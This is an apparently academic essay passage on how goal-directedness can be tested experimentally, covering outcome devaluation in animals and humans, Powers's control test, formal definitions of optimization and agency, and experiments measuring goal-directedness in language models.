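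In one experiment, students pressed a foot pedal to avoid an unpleasant shock to the left or right wrist. One group had two practice trials with each signal and the other had 33. The experimenters then visibly disconnected the electrode on one wrist. Longer practice did not make students more likely to keep pressing the pedal for that wrist. Another experiment closely replicated Tricomi's, with 51 people working for popcorn and M&Ms. People pressed about 2,100 times on average with one day of training and about 11,400 times with three, but both groups were equally quick to cut back on the snack they had just filled up on. The longer-trained group did report more often that they had pressed without having to remember to. An action can thus feel automatic and still depend on whether the person wants the result, so the test does not measure habit in the everyday sense.

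Two later teams also failed to replicate Tricomi's result, one with volunteers at several sites and one with volunteers in a brain scanner, as in the original. But they noticed that most people in both training groups had barely changed their pressing after eating their fill. They proposed that the task forms habits within one day, so further training has no added effect.

Vázquez-Millán, Martínez-López and colleagues (2026), in *The evaluation of devaluation*, suspected that many of these people still wanted the snack. Participants knew they would not have to eat what they earned, and some may have pressed to save food for later or out of boredom. The new experiment therefore used money. After training, pressing for one of the two rewards made the participant lose money instead. Of the 107 people in the analysis, 71 clearly adjusted their pressing: 31 of the 55 with short training and 40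 of the 52 with long training. If anything, more practice made people more responsive to the change, the opposite of what habit theory predicts.

The people who adjusted least tended to rate the devalued reward as less unpleasant, which suggests that the devaluation had not fully worked on them. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues reanalyzed the two earlier data sets and found a similar relation between pressing and changes in how much people liked the snacks. This supports their explanation but does not establish it, because the rank correlation in their own data was only 0.32 and whether the devaluation worked on a given person was not randomly assigned. For example, an inattentive participant might both misread the instructions and press without thinking.

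Contingency tests have not supported the habit theory either. *The degraded contingency test fails to detect habit induction in humans* (Molinero, Martínez-López and colleagues, 2025) reports three preregistered experiments with a stricter version of the test, in which responding prevents the reward. The experiments found no sign that extra training had produced habits. However, in a 2023 study, *A novel free-operant framework enables experimental habit induction in humans*, people trained through a phone game during everyday life, and longer training did make them less sensitive to devaluation. But the people who engaged most with the game, and so got the most practice, were more likely to stay goal-directed, which doesn't fit easily with a simple theory that repetition produces habits.

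These failures count more against a theory of how habits form than against outcome devaluation. Researchers using the test repeatedly got results they did not want, and they published them. The harder problem for the test is interpreting a person who keeps pressing. De Wit and colleagues point out that the test defines habit and goal-directed control each as the absence of the other, so persistence may reflect a strong habit or weak goal-directed control. According to Vázquez-Millán and colleagues, it may also reflect a goal that the experimenter failed to remove.

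### Disturbing a quantity to see what holds it steady

William Powers, the American control theorist whose ideas Hershberger was testing, looked for goals without using rewards. In his 1973 book *Behavior: The Control of Perception*, he argued that organisms act to keep what they perceive close to some intended value. In his test, an experimenter guesses which quantity a system is controlling, calculates how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing, and applies the disturbance. If the quantity changes as much as predicted, the guess was wrong. If it changes much less, the experimenter looks for the action that countered the disturbance and checks that the system can sense the quantity. The system should stop controlling the quantity when that sense is blocked.

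Take a room with a thermostat. Let D be the temperature the room would have without heating, H the number of degrees the heater adds, and T the resulting temperature, so that T = D + H. Suppose this thermostat heats in proportion to the shortfall from 20 degrees:

H = 50 × (20 − T), which gives T = (D + 1,000)/51.

On a mild day D is 10 and the room is at 19.8 degrees. A cold front lowers D to 0. If the thermostat did not respond, the room would cool by 10 degrees, but it cools by only 0.2, to 19.6, because the heater's contribution rises from 9.8 to 19.6 degrees. Room temperature therefore seems to be the controlled quantity.

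A second disturbance shows that the guess was slightly wrong. Someone places a candle beside the sensor, warming it by 5 degrees but hardly warming the room. If the thermostat did nothing, the sensor would read 24.6. Instead, the heater cuts back until the sensor reads 19.7 and the room has fallen to 14.7. The thermostat controls its sensor's reading, which keeps the room warm only while the sensor and the room are at the same temperature. Someone who watched the thermostat only on ordinary days would have inferred the wrong goal.

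The same method works on people. In a tracking task, a person moves a handle to keep a cursor on a mark. A computer adds a slowly changing disturbance that the person cannot see, so the cursor's position is the sum of the handle's position and the disturbance. If the disturbance would move the cursor 5 centimeters to the right, a practiced person moves the handle nearly 5 centimeters to the left, and the cursor barely moves.

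The test can even reveal which of two goals someone has secretly chosen. Suppose the handle moves two cursors, A and B, and the computer gives each its own random disturbance, a and b. The person picks A without telling anyone. With handle position h,

A = h + a and B = h + b.

If the person keeps A on the mark perfectly, h = −a, so A = 0 and B = b − a. If each disturbance has variance v, a measure of how widely it swings, then the handle also has variance v. If the handle moved independently of a cursor's disturbance, that cursor would have variance v + v = 2v. Cursor B has this variance, while cursor A has zero variance. Real people are less precise, but the cursor they are controlling still varies far less than it would if the handle moved independently of its disturbance.

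Cursor A guides the hand, but an observer who watched only the cursor and the handle might conclude that it has no influence. The cursor hardly moves while the hand moves all the time, so their movements show little relation. The observer could detect the influence by comparing the hand's movements with a disturbance that the person never sees.

### Are these external tests?

Outcome devaluation and Powers's test are both causal experiments. A coin can decide which rats become ill after eating, and the experimenter then compares

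P(press | do(pellets spoiled)) with P(press | do(pellets unspoiled)).

In the tracking task, the computer sets the disturbance and the experimenter measures its effect on the hand. People who accept such a result may still disagree about whether the rat's goal is to get pellets, as with the mouse and the cheese in the maze.

Devaluation does fairly well on prior acceptance. People reasoned this way long before 1981: if a man keeps going to a café after it stops serving the coffee he praised, his friends conclude that he was not going for the coffee. In the laboratory, however, the test and the definition developed together. The review of the nucleus accumbens cited above bases its definition of goal-directed behavior on devaluation and contingency degradation. If being goal-directed just means passing these tests, the tests cannot show that definition to be wrong. They could still contradict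 a definition written for other reasons, including some of the formal definitions that resemble them.

The test also depends little on theory, since it requires only a lever, food pellets, a drug that makes rats ill and a count of lever presses. But the experimenter has to guess the subject's goal before devaluing it. A rat that pressed the lever for something to do would keep pressing after the pellets were devalued, so its behavior would look habitual. A bored human volunteer might do the same.

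Devaluation tests do best on risk, since their results have surprised the researchers who ran them over forty years. They also settle arguments within their field, as the trial did for LaLonde's successors. Vázquez-Millán and colleagues disagree with the researchers they criticize about whether a particular snack had really lost its value, but both sides agree that someone who still presses for a snack they no longer want is acting out of habit. Allen and Bekoff never accepted that much, and it is hard to see what further experiment with rats would have changed their minds.

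Powers's test is as risky as devaluation, because a wrong guess such as cursor B clearly fails it. Psychologists never accepted it as widely, though. Its independence depends on what counts as part of the system. If someone pushes a marble up the side of a bowl, it rolls back to the bottom. Powers can say that the marble controls nothing, since it does only what gravity and the shape of the bowl already predict. But someone who counts the bowl and gravity as parts of the system could say that the system canceled the push. The experiment does not show which description is right.

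The thermostat passes Powers's test easily. It would also pass a crude version of devaluation, since turning down the dial reduces the heating. But if someone disconnected the heater so that it no longer warmed the room, the thermostat would still call for heat as long as the room stayed cold, so it would fail the test for belief, as the chicks did. When two large, well-run trials of clofibrate in the same kind of patient disagree, people look for a mistake in one of them, but a thermostat can pass Powers's test and fail Heyes and Dickinson's without any experimental error.

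## Definitions of goal-directedness and optimization, and the tests they supply

A formal definition might settle what two experiments on a thermostat leave open. Most definitions start from a utility function, a rule that gives each outcome a number, so that pursuing a goal means making the number as large as possible. Unfortunately, every behavior maximizes some utility function. Write b for exactly what a system did, down to the last movement, and let

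U(behavior) = 1 if the behavior is b, and 0 otherwise.

No other behavior available to the system would score higher than b. A rat that keeps pressing a lever for pellets it dislikes maximizes a function that rewards pressing, and a broken thermostat that stays off maximizes one that rewards staying off.

The triviality problem is that if any function can count as a goal, an experimenter who finds that a system did not pursue one goal can always write down another that it pursued perfectly, so no result could show that the system lacks a goal. A definition therefore has to restrict which functions count. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* mentions two ways to do this: leaving the system's own actions out of the utility function so that it rewards only their effects, or penalizing complicated functions. Changing the system's circumstances also helps, because the experimenter can then check whether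 a function that fit the old behavior also fits the new behavior.

### Optimization as hitting a small target

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who co-founded MIRI, proposed a way to measure optimization on its own, without saying what is doing it. Yudkowsky (2008), in *Measuring Optimization Power*, asks how small a target a process has hit. The calculation requires a ranking of the possible outcomes and a measure, meaning a rule for how much weight each outcome carries. Then

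optimization power = log₂(weight of all outcomes ÷ weight of outcomes at least as good as the one reached).

An outcome in the best 1/1,024 scores 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024.

The score depends heavily on the ranking and the measure. Five books can stand on a shelf in 120 orders. If all orders are equally likely, finding the books in alphabetical order scores log₂ 120, or 6.9 bits, for someone who ranks that order first. Someone who only wants the dictionary at the left end counts 24 orders as equally good, so the score is log₂ 5, or 2.3 bits. For someone who ranks alphabetical order last, the same outcome scores 0. If the books would have been in alphabetical order half the time anyway, because the shop delivers them that way, the outcome scores only 1 bit, even for the person who ranks it first.

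Yudkowsky intends the measure to describe how probable the outcomes are when nothing is optimizing. *Towards Measures of Optimisation* (2023), a later review of such proposals, describes this as a default distribution over outcomes, which one can read as what would happen if the agent did nothing. An experimenter could therefore remove the supposed optimizer in a random half of the cases and record how often the outcome is at least as good without it. This is an ordinary randomized trial, so it doesn't depend on any theory of goals, and its result can easily disappoint the experimenter.

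However, the trial only measures how much difference something makes. Daniel Filan raised this problem in a 2018 post titled *Bottle Caps Aren't Optimisers*. Water would spill from a bottle without its cap, but hardly anyone would call the cap an optimizer. Suppose an uncapped bottle in a bag keeps its water on one journey in 1,024. A cap that always keeps the water in then scores 10 bits, the same as a chess program that found the best of 1,024 equally likely moves.

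Yudkowsky's post partly answers the triviality problem by requiring more than a high score. If someone flips a coin 30 times and gets a random-looking sequence, a ranking that puts this exact sequence on top gives it 30 bits. Yudkowsky replies that describing something as having goals is only worthwhile if it shortens the total description of what happens. Stating a ranking that singles out one sequence of 30 flips takes about 30 bits, so the description gets no shorter. He adds that there must be no better description that avoids goals. If a coin always lands heads, we can say that without adding that it wants to. The water stays in the bottle because the cap is in the way, and this explanation is shorter than any story about what the cap is for.

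This answer works for bottle caps, but it makes the criterion less objective because, as Yudkowsky says, it depends on what an observer knows. A sufficiently powerful mind could predict people as if they were machinery and would not need to mention their goals. In the comments he discusses a program that plays provably correct checkers, and thinks his argument may imply that playing checkers takes no optimization power, since the solution is now as mechanical as water running downhill. Another commenter answered that a problem with a known solution can still take optimization to solve. They agreed about how the program plays, so watching more games would not have settled the disagreement.

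A different commenter found a statistical flaw. If any optimizer that might be present would achieve at least 100 bits, then a 10-bit outcome is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance produces an outcome that good only once in 1,024 tries. To interpret an outcome, one has to compare how probable it is with an optimizer and without one.

### Optimization as recovery

Flint (2020), in *The ground of optimization*, defines optimization in terms of physical systems rather than rankings. An optimizing system moves predictably toward a small set of target configurations from a broad range of starting points, despite disturbances along the way. To test for this, one starts the system in many different states, disturbs it as it moves, and checks whether it still reaches the target configurations. This is close to Powers's test, but Flint treats the thing that optimizes and the thing being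 optimized as one system instead of looking for a separate controller.

The bottle cap fails this test because spilled water does not flow back into the bottle, so the capped bottle reaches its target only if it starts there. The marble in the bowl passes, since it returns to the bottom from anywhere on the sides. Flint can accept this because he is defining optimization, but it means his test can't distinguish a mouse from a marble.

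The definition also depends on the target being "small". Nearly every animal ends up dead from nearly any starting point, whatever happens to it along the way. Death is a bad candidate for a target only because there are so many ways to be dead, and deciding how many is too many requires a measure over configurations. So although Flint replaces Yudkowsky's ranking with an experiment, he still needs something like Yudkowsky's measure.

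### Agents and devices

The philosopher Daniel Dennett held that people are justified in treating something as having beliefs and desires when this helps them predict what it will do. He called this the intentional stance. Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018), in *Agents and Devices*, turned it into a calculation. A device follows a rule that leads from what it senses to what it does. An agent takes the actions that best serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. If both descriptions are equally probable beforehand, then

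P(agent | behavior) = P(behavior | agent) ÷ [P(behavior | agent) + P(behavior | device)].

Each term on the right averages over many possible goals or rules, so a single goal tailored to the behavior adds little to the average. This limits the triviality problem. The formula also answers the commenter's objection to Yudkowsky, because it compares the probability of the same behavior under both descriptions.

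They tried the formula on a triangle that moves around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. In the device descriptions, the triangle chooses each move based on its last move and whatever is in front of it, while in the agent descriptions it heads for one of the balloons. The table shows the negative natural logarithm of the probability each description gave to the triangle's path, so a lower number means a better prediction.

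| Path | Device | Agent | Better description |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running in circles for 25 steps | 18.0 | 37.5 | Device |
| Straight to the magenta balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 | Agent |
| To the blue balloon in 66 steps, where 36 would do | 83.5 | 72.0 | Agent |
| 100 random steps | 141.6 | 144.1 | Device |

For the path to the magenta balloon, the difference of 6.85 makes the agent description about 940 times as probable. For the 25 circling steps, guessing uniformly among four options at each step would have scored 25 × ln 4, or 34.7, which is slightly better than the agent description did.

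These verdicts are sensible, but they depend on which descriptions are compared. In another run, the triangle set off toward one balloon and then turned toward another. The device description scored 64.5, an agent with a single fixed goal scored 92.1, and an agent that may occasionally change its goal scored 30.3. The same path is therefore attributed to a device or an agent depending on whether the observer considers agents that can change goals. Orseau and colleagues acknowledge that the probability is subjective and includes the observer's biases and background knowledge. They discuss the thermostat as a borderline case, because "if it is too cold, start heating" and "keep the temperature near the setting" are about equally simple.

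A more serious difficulty is that the test ignores why the triangle moves as it does. The simulator lets an experimenter make the triangle follow any list of moves. If someone steers it to the magenta balloon this way, the test labels it an agent, though the only goal involved may be the experimenter's. Kenton and colleagues make a similar complaint with the example of a rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe, where a method that looks only at what a system does can mistake an accidental fit for a purpose. They also point out that when a system makes a single yes-or-no choice, naming a goal can't make the description of its behavior any shorter.

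### Changing what the actions do

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar et al., 2022) defines agents, roughly, as systems that would change their behavior if their actions influenced the world differently. A rock in a pipe would not change size if the pipe were wider, and a bottle cap would not change if the bottle had a wider neck. Of all the definitions, this one comes closest to describing an experiment that someone could run on an animal.

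Their example is a mouse in the middle of three squares. It chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, and it ends up where it meant to go with probability 0.75 and on the opposite side otherwise. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. The mouse's chances of getting the cheese are

going right: 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70

going left: 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30.

The experimenter then moves the cheese, so that it is on the left with probability 0.9, and gives the mouse many trials to learn this. The two chances swap, so a mouse that is after the cheese should start choosing left. The experimenter can also put the cheese back and change the ice, so that the mouse slides the wrong way 75% of the time. This swaps the chances too, so the mouse should again choose left, though it will now usually end up on the right. In the formal version, the location of the cheese and the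 slipperiness of the ice are mechanism variables, which describe how the ordinary variables depend on one another. If changing a mechanism variable changes the mouse's way of choosing, the graph gets an arrow from that variable to the mouse's way of choosing.

A further step separates what the mouse wants from its means of getting it. Suppose the experimenter hands out cheese by lottery, regardless of where the mouse ends up. A mouse that only wanted cheese should then stop responding to the ice, because the ice no longer affects its chance of getting any, while a mouse that likes the right-hand square for its own sake would keep adjusting to it. An observer who only watched the mouse go right and eat could not tell which kind it was.

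Some of the results are unexpected. The thermostat is not an agent, because it would go on calling for heat even if the heater cooled the room. But its designers would have built it differently for such a heater, so the thermostat and the process that created it together count as an agent. Kenton and colleagues similarly conclude that when a program learns from rewards and then stops learning, the training process is an agent but the finished program generally is not. Hershberger's chicks, most of which never learned to back away from a cup that retreated from them, would presumably count as agents only together with their evolution.

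A mouse can fail this test by not adjusting. But failure is ambiguous, as it was for Heyes and Dickinson's thirsty rats, because the system may not have found out that its actions now have different effects. Kenton and colleagues write that humans would usually adapt "if suitably informed". Someone who still wants to call a system an agent after it fails can always say that it was not informed.

A second weakness is that the answer depends on how the experimenter draws the graph. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* points out that the definition doesn't specify which variables count as mechanisms. One can draw the mouse and its cheese with or without mechanism variables, and the algorithm finds an agent only in the graph that has them, although both graphs describe the same situation. In a post summarizing *Discovering Agents*, the researchers accept that whether something is a decision or a goal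 depends on the chosen variables, which they call a frame. One reader commented that a mechanism variable that nobody can alter or separately observe exists only in the modeler's imagination. That seems right, but the objection doesn't apply when the experimenter can move the cheese or change the ice.

Kenton and colleagues also used their algorithm to correct a diagram of an AI system with two parts, an actor that chooses actions and a critic that predicts how much reward they will bring. A plausible diagram showed only the critic as an agent, which implied that the system was not trying to influence its reward. Their algorithm finds two agents, so this conclusion no longer follows. They call the first diagram wrong because the system is trying to influence its reward "in an intuitive and practical sense". In this example, the researchers could check the algorithm's answer only against their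 own intuition about what the system is trying to do.

### Scoring a choice between two options

MacDermott and colleagues wanted a score instead of a yes or no. Their measure, maximum entropy goal-directedness, asks how much better one can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a given utility function than by guessing at random. They allow for every level of competence. Among all the ways of choosing that achieve a given average utility, they take the most random one (the one with maximum entropy), so as to assume nothing beyond the goal. For a single decision among n options, this gives

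P_β(option) = exp(β × utility of the option) ÷ sum of the same expression over all options

score = highest value, over all β, of E[ln P_β(choice)] − ln(1/n).

E is the average over the choices the system actually makes. β measures how consistently the imagined agent pursues the goal. At β = 0 the agent chooses at random, at large positive values it nearly always takes the best option, and at large negative values it nearly always takes the worst.

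Let a mouse choose between a move that gets cheese, with utility 1, and one that does not, with utility −1. Suppose it takes the better move 90% of the time. The best prediction is the β that also gives the better move a probability of 0.9. That requires exp(2β) = 9, so β = ln 3, or about 1.10, and

score = 0.9 × ln 0.9 + 0.1 × ln 0.1 + ln 2 = −0.325 + 0.693 = 0.368.

The score is in nats, and one bit is 0.69 nats. The paper's example is a mouse that chooses correctly 80% of the time. The same calculation gives β = ln 2 and a score of 0.19 for this mouse, matching the published figures.

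| Share of better choices | 0% | 10% | 50% | 80% | 90% | 100% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Score in nats | 0.69 | 0.37 | 0 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.69 |

The score can be read as evidence. If the mouse gets nine of ten choices right, that record is about 40 times as probable under the best-fitting goal-directed model as under a coin flip, and 40 is roughly e^(10 × 0.368).

The formula measures how much the mouse's choices depend on the cheese, so a mouse that always runs away from the cheese scores as high as one that always runs to it. MacDermott and colleagues defend this on the grounds that neither pattern is likely to be an accident, and they offer a version that gives a negative score to a system that does worse than chance.

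The triviality problem returns when the utility function rewards the system's own actions. Any system that always responds the same way to a given situation gets the maximum score with respect to its own actions, so MacDermott and colleagues say that measuring how goal-directed a language model is toward the text it produces would not be very insightful. The score is informative only for a target that the system can influence but that is distinct from its actions. If the system cannot influence the target, the score is provably zero.

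They tried the measure in a small simulated grid with a cliff along one edge and a wind that sometimes blows the walker toward it. They took a policy that aims for the goal and made more and more of its moves random. With 10% random moves it scored 2.4 nats with respect to the true reward, with 50% it scored 0.2, and with 90% almost nothing. This shows that the program works, but it hardly tests the definition, because the formula guarantees that purely random behavior scores zero.

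In a second experiment every policy was optimal, and the goal grew from one square to four. The score with respect to the true reward fell from 37.8 to 21.4 and then 16.8, and rose slightly to 18.9 for the largest goal. Reaching an easy goal is little evidence that a policy is aiming for it. A search for the utility function that made the policy look most goal-directed gave scores between about 32 and 35. For the one-square goal, this search should have given at least the true reward's score of 37.8, but it averaged 34.3. The paper explains that the search yields only a lower bound.

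The measure's largest gap is that it compares a goal only with random guessing. A rat that presses a lever out of habit is as predictable as one that presses to get food, so both get the same score as long as pressing brings food. Spoiling the food would distinguish the two. MacDermott and colleagues say that the score describes behavior only in the observed circumstances, and they leave extending it to changed circumstances for future work.

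### Do the definitions agree?

Applying each definition to three simple objects shows how much the definitions differ. Most of these verdicts follow from the definitions but do not appear in the papers.

| Definition | Bottle cap | Thermostat | Marble in a bowl |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bits of optimization, compared with removing the object or leaving the outcome to chance | High score | High score | High score |
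| Recovery from many starting points | No | Yes, together with the room | Yes, together with the bowl |
| Better described as an agent than as a device | No | Borderline | No |
| Would adapt if its actions had other effects | No | No, except together with its designers | No |
| Maximum entropy goal-directedness | Zero, since it has only one option | High score | High score, if its direction counts as a choice |

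Researchers do use cases like these to test definitions. Filan's bottle cap counts against one definition and the rock in the pipe against another, and people agreed that caps and rocks have no goals long before anyone wrote the definitions. Such cases meet all three conditions for an external test in a modest way, but they work only where everyone already knows the answer. By contrast, nobody knew whether clofibrate would keep men alive until researchers ran the trial. People don't agree on whether a thermostat has goals, and the definitions can't settle the question because they classify it differently.

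### Looking inside the system

If behavior leaves the matter open, perhaps the system's internal workings do not. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, define goal-directedness by how a policy might have come about. They consider three ways to generate one: choose a policy completely at random, draw a random reward function and find a policy that is nearly optimal for it, or do the same with a sparse reward function, which rewards only a few states and so demands looking further ahead. A policy's score is the ratio of how probable it is under a more goal-directed method to how probable it is under a less goal-directed one, for instance

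G = P(policy | optimized for random rewards) ÷ P(policy | random).

If the two methods are equally common, G equals p ÷ (1 − p), where p is the probability that the policy came from the more goal-directed method. A trained classifier estimates p. If its estimate is 80%, G is 4.

The first experiment used 10,000 small decision problems with ten states and four actions, half of them solved and half given random policies. The most useful clue for telling the two kinds of policy apart was whether a policy ever stayed in the same state. Optimized policies did this less often and tended to reach more states. The second experiment fine-tuned a language model, LLaMA-2-7B, on mathematics problems. In one version the training signal came from every token (a word or part of a word), and in another it came from a single random token. A classifier trained on the models' internal activity could also tell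 these versions apart when the models had learned from a different set of problems, and it placed a ten-token version between them.

The test could have failed, because Xu and Rivera knew how they had trained each model and could tell if the classifier was wrong. The classifier identified the training method correctly, but the experiment does not test whether learning from one token in each text makes a language model more goal-directed. Xu and Rivera say that a ground truth for goal-directedness is hard to establish because definitions vary.

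### Can anyone measure goals objectively?

Rajcic and Søgaard object both to scoring behavior and to looking inside the system. Several of their objections concern odd cases, such as a grid with no cheese, or one where a black hole swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. Random wandering is then as good a strategy as any, so they argue that one can't distinguish it from pursuit. This matters little for MacDermott's score. If both moves have the same utility, the formula predicts a coin flip at every value of β, and the score is zero whatever the mouse does. Rajcic and Søgaard partly concede this, but add that zero is then also the highest possible score. A mouse may still want cheese that is not there, but an experimenter who suspects this can add some and watch whether the mouse goes to it.

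Their granularity problem is harder. They ask how anyone could tell whether a system's goal has a given list of n conditions or the same list with one more. Their puzzles about wanting cheese tomorrow, or only with olives, are of this kind. So is the question of whether a tennis player wants to win a match or to win it by a certain margin.

The best reply is that each added condition suggests its own experiment. To test whether the mouse wants cheese in general or only mozzarella, an experimenter can flip a coin to choose which kind to put in the maze and see whether the mouse's behavior changes. If two descriptions predict the same choices in every situation anyone could arrange, there may be nothing left to disagree about. Causal claims have the same problem. A trial of clofibrate tests a particular capsule at a particular dose, and it does not show which part of the molecule matters. Hernán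 and Taubman's complaint about obesity was also about how specifically the cause was described. Investigators handle this by stating which treatment they gave.

The reply works only for experiments that vary the conditions, and the scores alone don't determine the right level of detail. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system can influence a target only through an intermediate step, and nothing else links its choices to the target, its score for the intermediate step is at least as high as its score for the target. For the mouse on the ice, the score for reaching the right-hand square is therefore at least as high as the score for getting cheese. Someone who picked the highest score would tend to pick the means over the end. The cheese lottery suggested by Kenton and colleagues' definition could distinguish the two.

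Rajcic and Søgaard also add a second mouse. Each mouse's best move now depends on the other's, so the graph has a loop and the calculations soon become unmanageable. This is a practical obstacle, and a serious one when measuring AI systems that interact with people and each other. It doesn't show that goals exist only in the observer's mind, any more than the difficulty of predicting three orbiting bodies shows that gravity does. An experimenter can remove the loop by training one mouse to move at random and treating it as part of the other's surroundings, but this changes the situation that the measurement was supposed to describe.

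They argue against Xu and Rivera that the same goal can have quite different mechanisms in different systems, so a classifier trained on some of them need not recognize the others. Part of the goal may also lie outside the system. A mouse that has learned to search for something yellow is in effect searching for cheese if cheese is the only yellow thing around, but nothing inside the mouse refers to cheese. And without exact criteria for having a goal, nobody can check whether the classifier is reliable. This last objection seems decisive against reading Xu and Rivera's classifier as a detector of goals. The other two show that looking inside a system is not enough to identify its goal. In the mouse's case, putting a yellow toy in the grid would reveal whether it is after cheese or anything yellow.

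To support the argument, they trained up to 1,000 simple neural networks, each on one of two tasks that involved sorting points into two groups. They then tested whether a second program could identify each network's task from its raw weights, the numbers that training had adjusted. Neither a linear program nor a more flexible one did better than chance. They conclude that networks do not directly encode their goals.

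This is weak evidence. Xu and Rivera used a model's internal activity while it processed text, not its raw weights, and they asked a different question. Raw weights are also hard to interpret, because reordering a network's hidden units changes the list of weights without changing what the network does. Rajcic and Søgaard allow that their classifier's design might be at fault, though they doubt it. A much easier way to learn which task a network was trained on is to give it points from both tasks and see which ones it classifies correctly. This would almost always work unless the two tasks have nearly the same solution. The network therefore contained the information, and the experiment shows only that one method failed to find it.

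Their general argument, that a score only shows how well some model fits a system, does not depend on any of these cases. If Dennett is right, several descriptions may be equally useful for prediction in different contexts, and it is inconsistent to treat a score as a property of the system. MacDermott and colleagues partly agree, since they say their score measures the evidence a set of variables provides.

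The score is relative, but it isn't arbitrary. The speed of a train is also relative to a frame of reference, and everyone who uses the same frame gets the same speed. Likewise, people who agree on the cheese, the two moves and the mouse's record will all calculate 0.37, and can check whether the model predicts the next ten choices. The analogy is limited, because physicists can convert a speed from one frame to another, but no formula converts a verdict about agents and devices into a verdict about adaptation. The thermostat, for example, is borderline by one definition and not an agent by the other.

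Rajcic and Søgaard think researchers can keep using these measures if they state their assumptions. They recommend watching many agents interact in realistic simulations and looking for features such as persistence and sensitivity to norms, without first deciding what anyone's goal is. They cite a study in which the brain activity of mice tracked their progress through a task, apparently without representing a specific goal. Simulations would produce behavior that nobody planned, but the granularity problem would remain. An observer who says that a simulated agent persisted must also say what it persisted in, and whether it was still doing the same thing after its circumstances changed.

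## Experiments on the goals of AI systems

Researchers can give a language model a goal in writing, which they can't do with a rat. They then know which goal the model was given and can test how hard it tries to reach it. A poor result doesn't show how hard it tried, because the model may lack the ability.

### Ability and willingness

Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, try to separate the two. They define goal-directedness as the propensity to use one's available resources and capabilities to achieve a given goal, and calculate it as

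goal-directedness = (actual result − result of random choices) ÷ (result with full use of its capabilities − result of random choices).

A score of 1 means the model did as well as its abilities allow, and 0 means it did no better than chance. A score clearly above 1 would show that the researchers had misjudged its abilities.

In one task, the model has to build the tallest two-block tower it can from a set of three, four or five blocks, each between 5 and 10 centimeters high. It can measure each block as often as it likes. Each measurement has a typical random error of 10%, and the instructions explain that repeated measurements help. With five blocks, a random pair makes a tower of 15 centimeters on average, and the two tallest make one of 17.5. When the five blocks are ordered by height, neighboring blocks differ by only 0.83 centimeters on average, about as much as the error in a single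 measurement. Averaging nine measurements cuts that error to a third.

To find out what a model could do, the researchers gave it measuring as a separate task and recorded its errors. They then simulated 10,000 towers built by a model that makes such errors and always stacks the two blocks it estimates to be tallest. If the simulated towers average 17.3 centimeters and the model's real ones average 16.5, its goal-directedness is (16.5 − 15) ÷ (17.3 − 15), or about 0.65.

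The other tasks involve splitting blocks into two towers of nearly equal height. In some versions the model also has to build the towers while one action in five goes wrong at random and passages from Wikipedia interrupt it.

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in early 2025. Newer models have since overtaken them all. Most of the eight did not make full use of their abilities, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest to doing so. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was the first step of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one run, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take several measurements, and then used the numbers it had. Telling Gemini 2.0 Flash to "really go for it" improved its towers, but they still fell far short of what its abilities allowed.

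The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that the score measures something fairly stable. But the score relies on models making a full effort on the small tasks. If a model also measures carelessly when measuring is its only job, the researchers underestimate its ability and overestimate its goal-directedness.

The score also covers only the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained a model to give short answers and finish quickly, so a model that measures once may be pursuing a different goal effectively. Everitt and colleagues acknowledge this and compare it to how animals weigh an explicit goal against saving energy.

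They also count how many measurements a model takes before it stops, as psychologists count how long a person keeps working for a reward. They concede that this count can't distinguish deliberate measuring from habit, since weaker models sometimes get stuck repeating the same output. They list outcome devaluation among the tests used on people but don't include it in their tasks, though it would be easy to add. After a few measurements, the experimenter could tell the model that the tower's height no longer matters. A model that was measuring to build a tall tower should stop, while a model stuck in a loop would carry on.

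### A key without a door

Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, came closer to the experiments on animals. They had GPT-OSS-20B, an OpenAI model with public weights, move through a grid to a goal square one step at a time, with the whole grid shown to it as text. The model made the best possible move 97.3% of the time on the smallest grids and 78.7% on the largest. It always made the best move on grids without walls, but only 66.6% of the time in mazes. Rotating or mirroring the grid made no significant difference.

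In one set of grids, a locked door blocked the way and the model had to fetch a key first. It succeeded every time. With the door removed and the key left in place, the model still picked up the key in 17% of runs, and 75% of its wasted moves were toward the key. Where two equally short paths led to the goal, with a key on one of them, it picked up the key in 67.3% of runs. It also reached the goal less often than in identical grids without the key (71.4% against 75.5%), but chance could easily produce that difference.

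This resembles contingency degradation, in which food arrives whether or not the animal presses the lever. Fetching the key no longer achieved anything, but the model sometimes fetched it anyway. Arghal and colleagues suspect that it learned during training to associate keys with progress in games. A psychologist might call that a habit. But psychologists who train a rat know what pressing the lever used to bring, while nobody knows exactly what GPT-OSS-20B learned about keys. The prompt also explained what the key was, which may have suggested that it mattered.

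Arghal and colleagues also trained probes, small programs that try to read information from a model's internal activity, to find out what the model represented at each square of the grid. The better kind of probe identified about 70% of squares correctly and placed the goal, on average, less than two squares from its true position. An average of 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were right on the grid that the probe recovered, so many of the model's mistakes might come from an imprecise internal map rather than a lack of goal-directedness.

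Some of that agreement is probably luck, because at least one of the four possible moves is right on any map. The real grid also predicted the model's moves better than the recovered one did. The recovered grid did better once the researchers allowed several candidate positions for the model and the goal, but having more candidates also makes it easier for any move to count as right.

To test whether the model's internal map guides its moves, researchers replaced some of the model's activity with activity from a grid where the goal or the model's position was different. Changing a single layer of the network at the points where the probes had read the map did not alter the model's moves. The moves changed only when all layers were changed at once, and only at certain points in the text. Probes only observe the model's activity, whereas replacing that activity is an intervention in Pearl's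 sense. It is still unclear whether the model uses what the probes read to choose its moves.

### Goals that researchers plant

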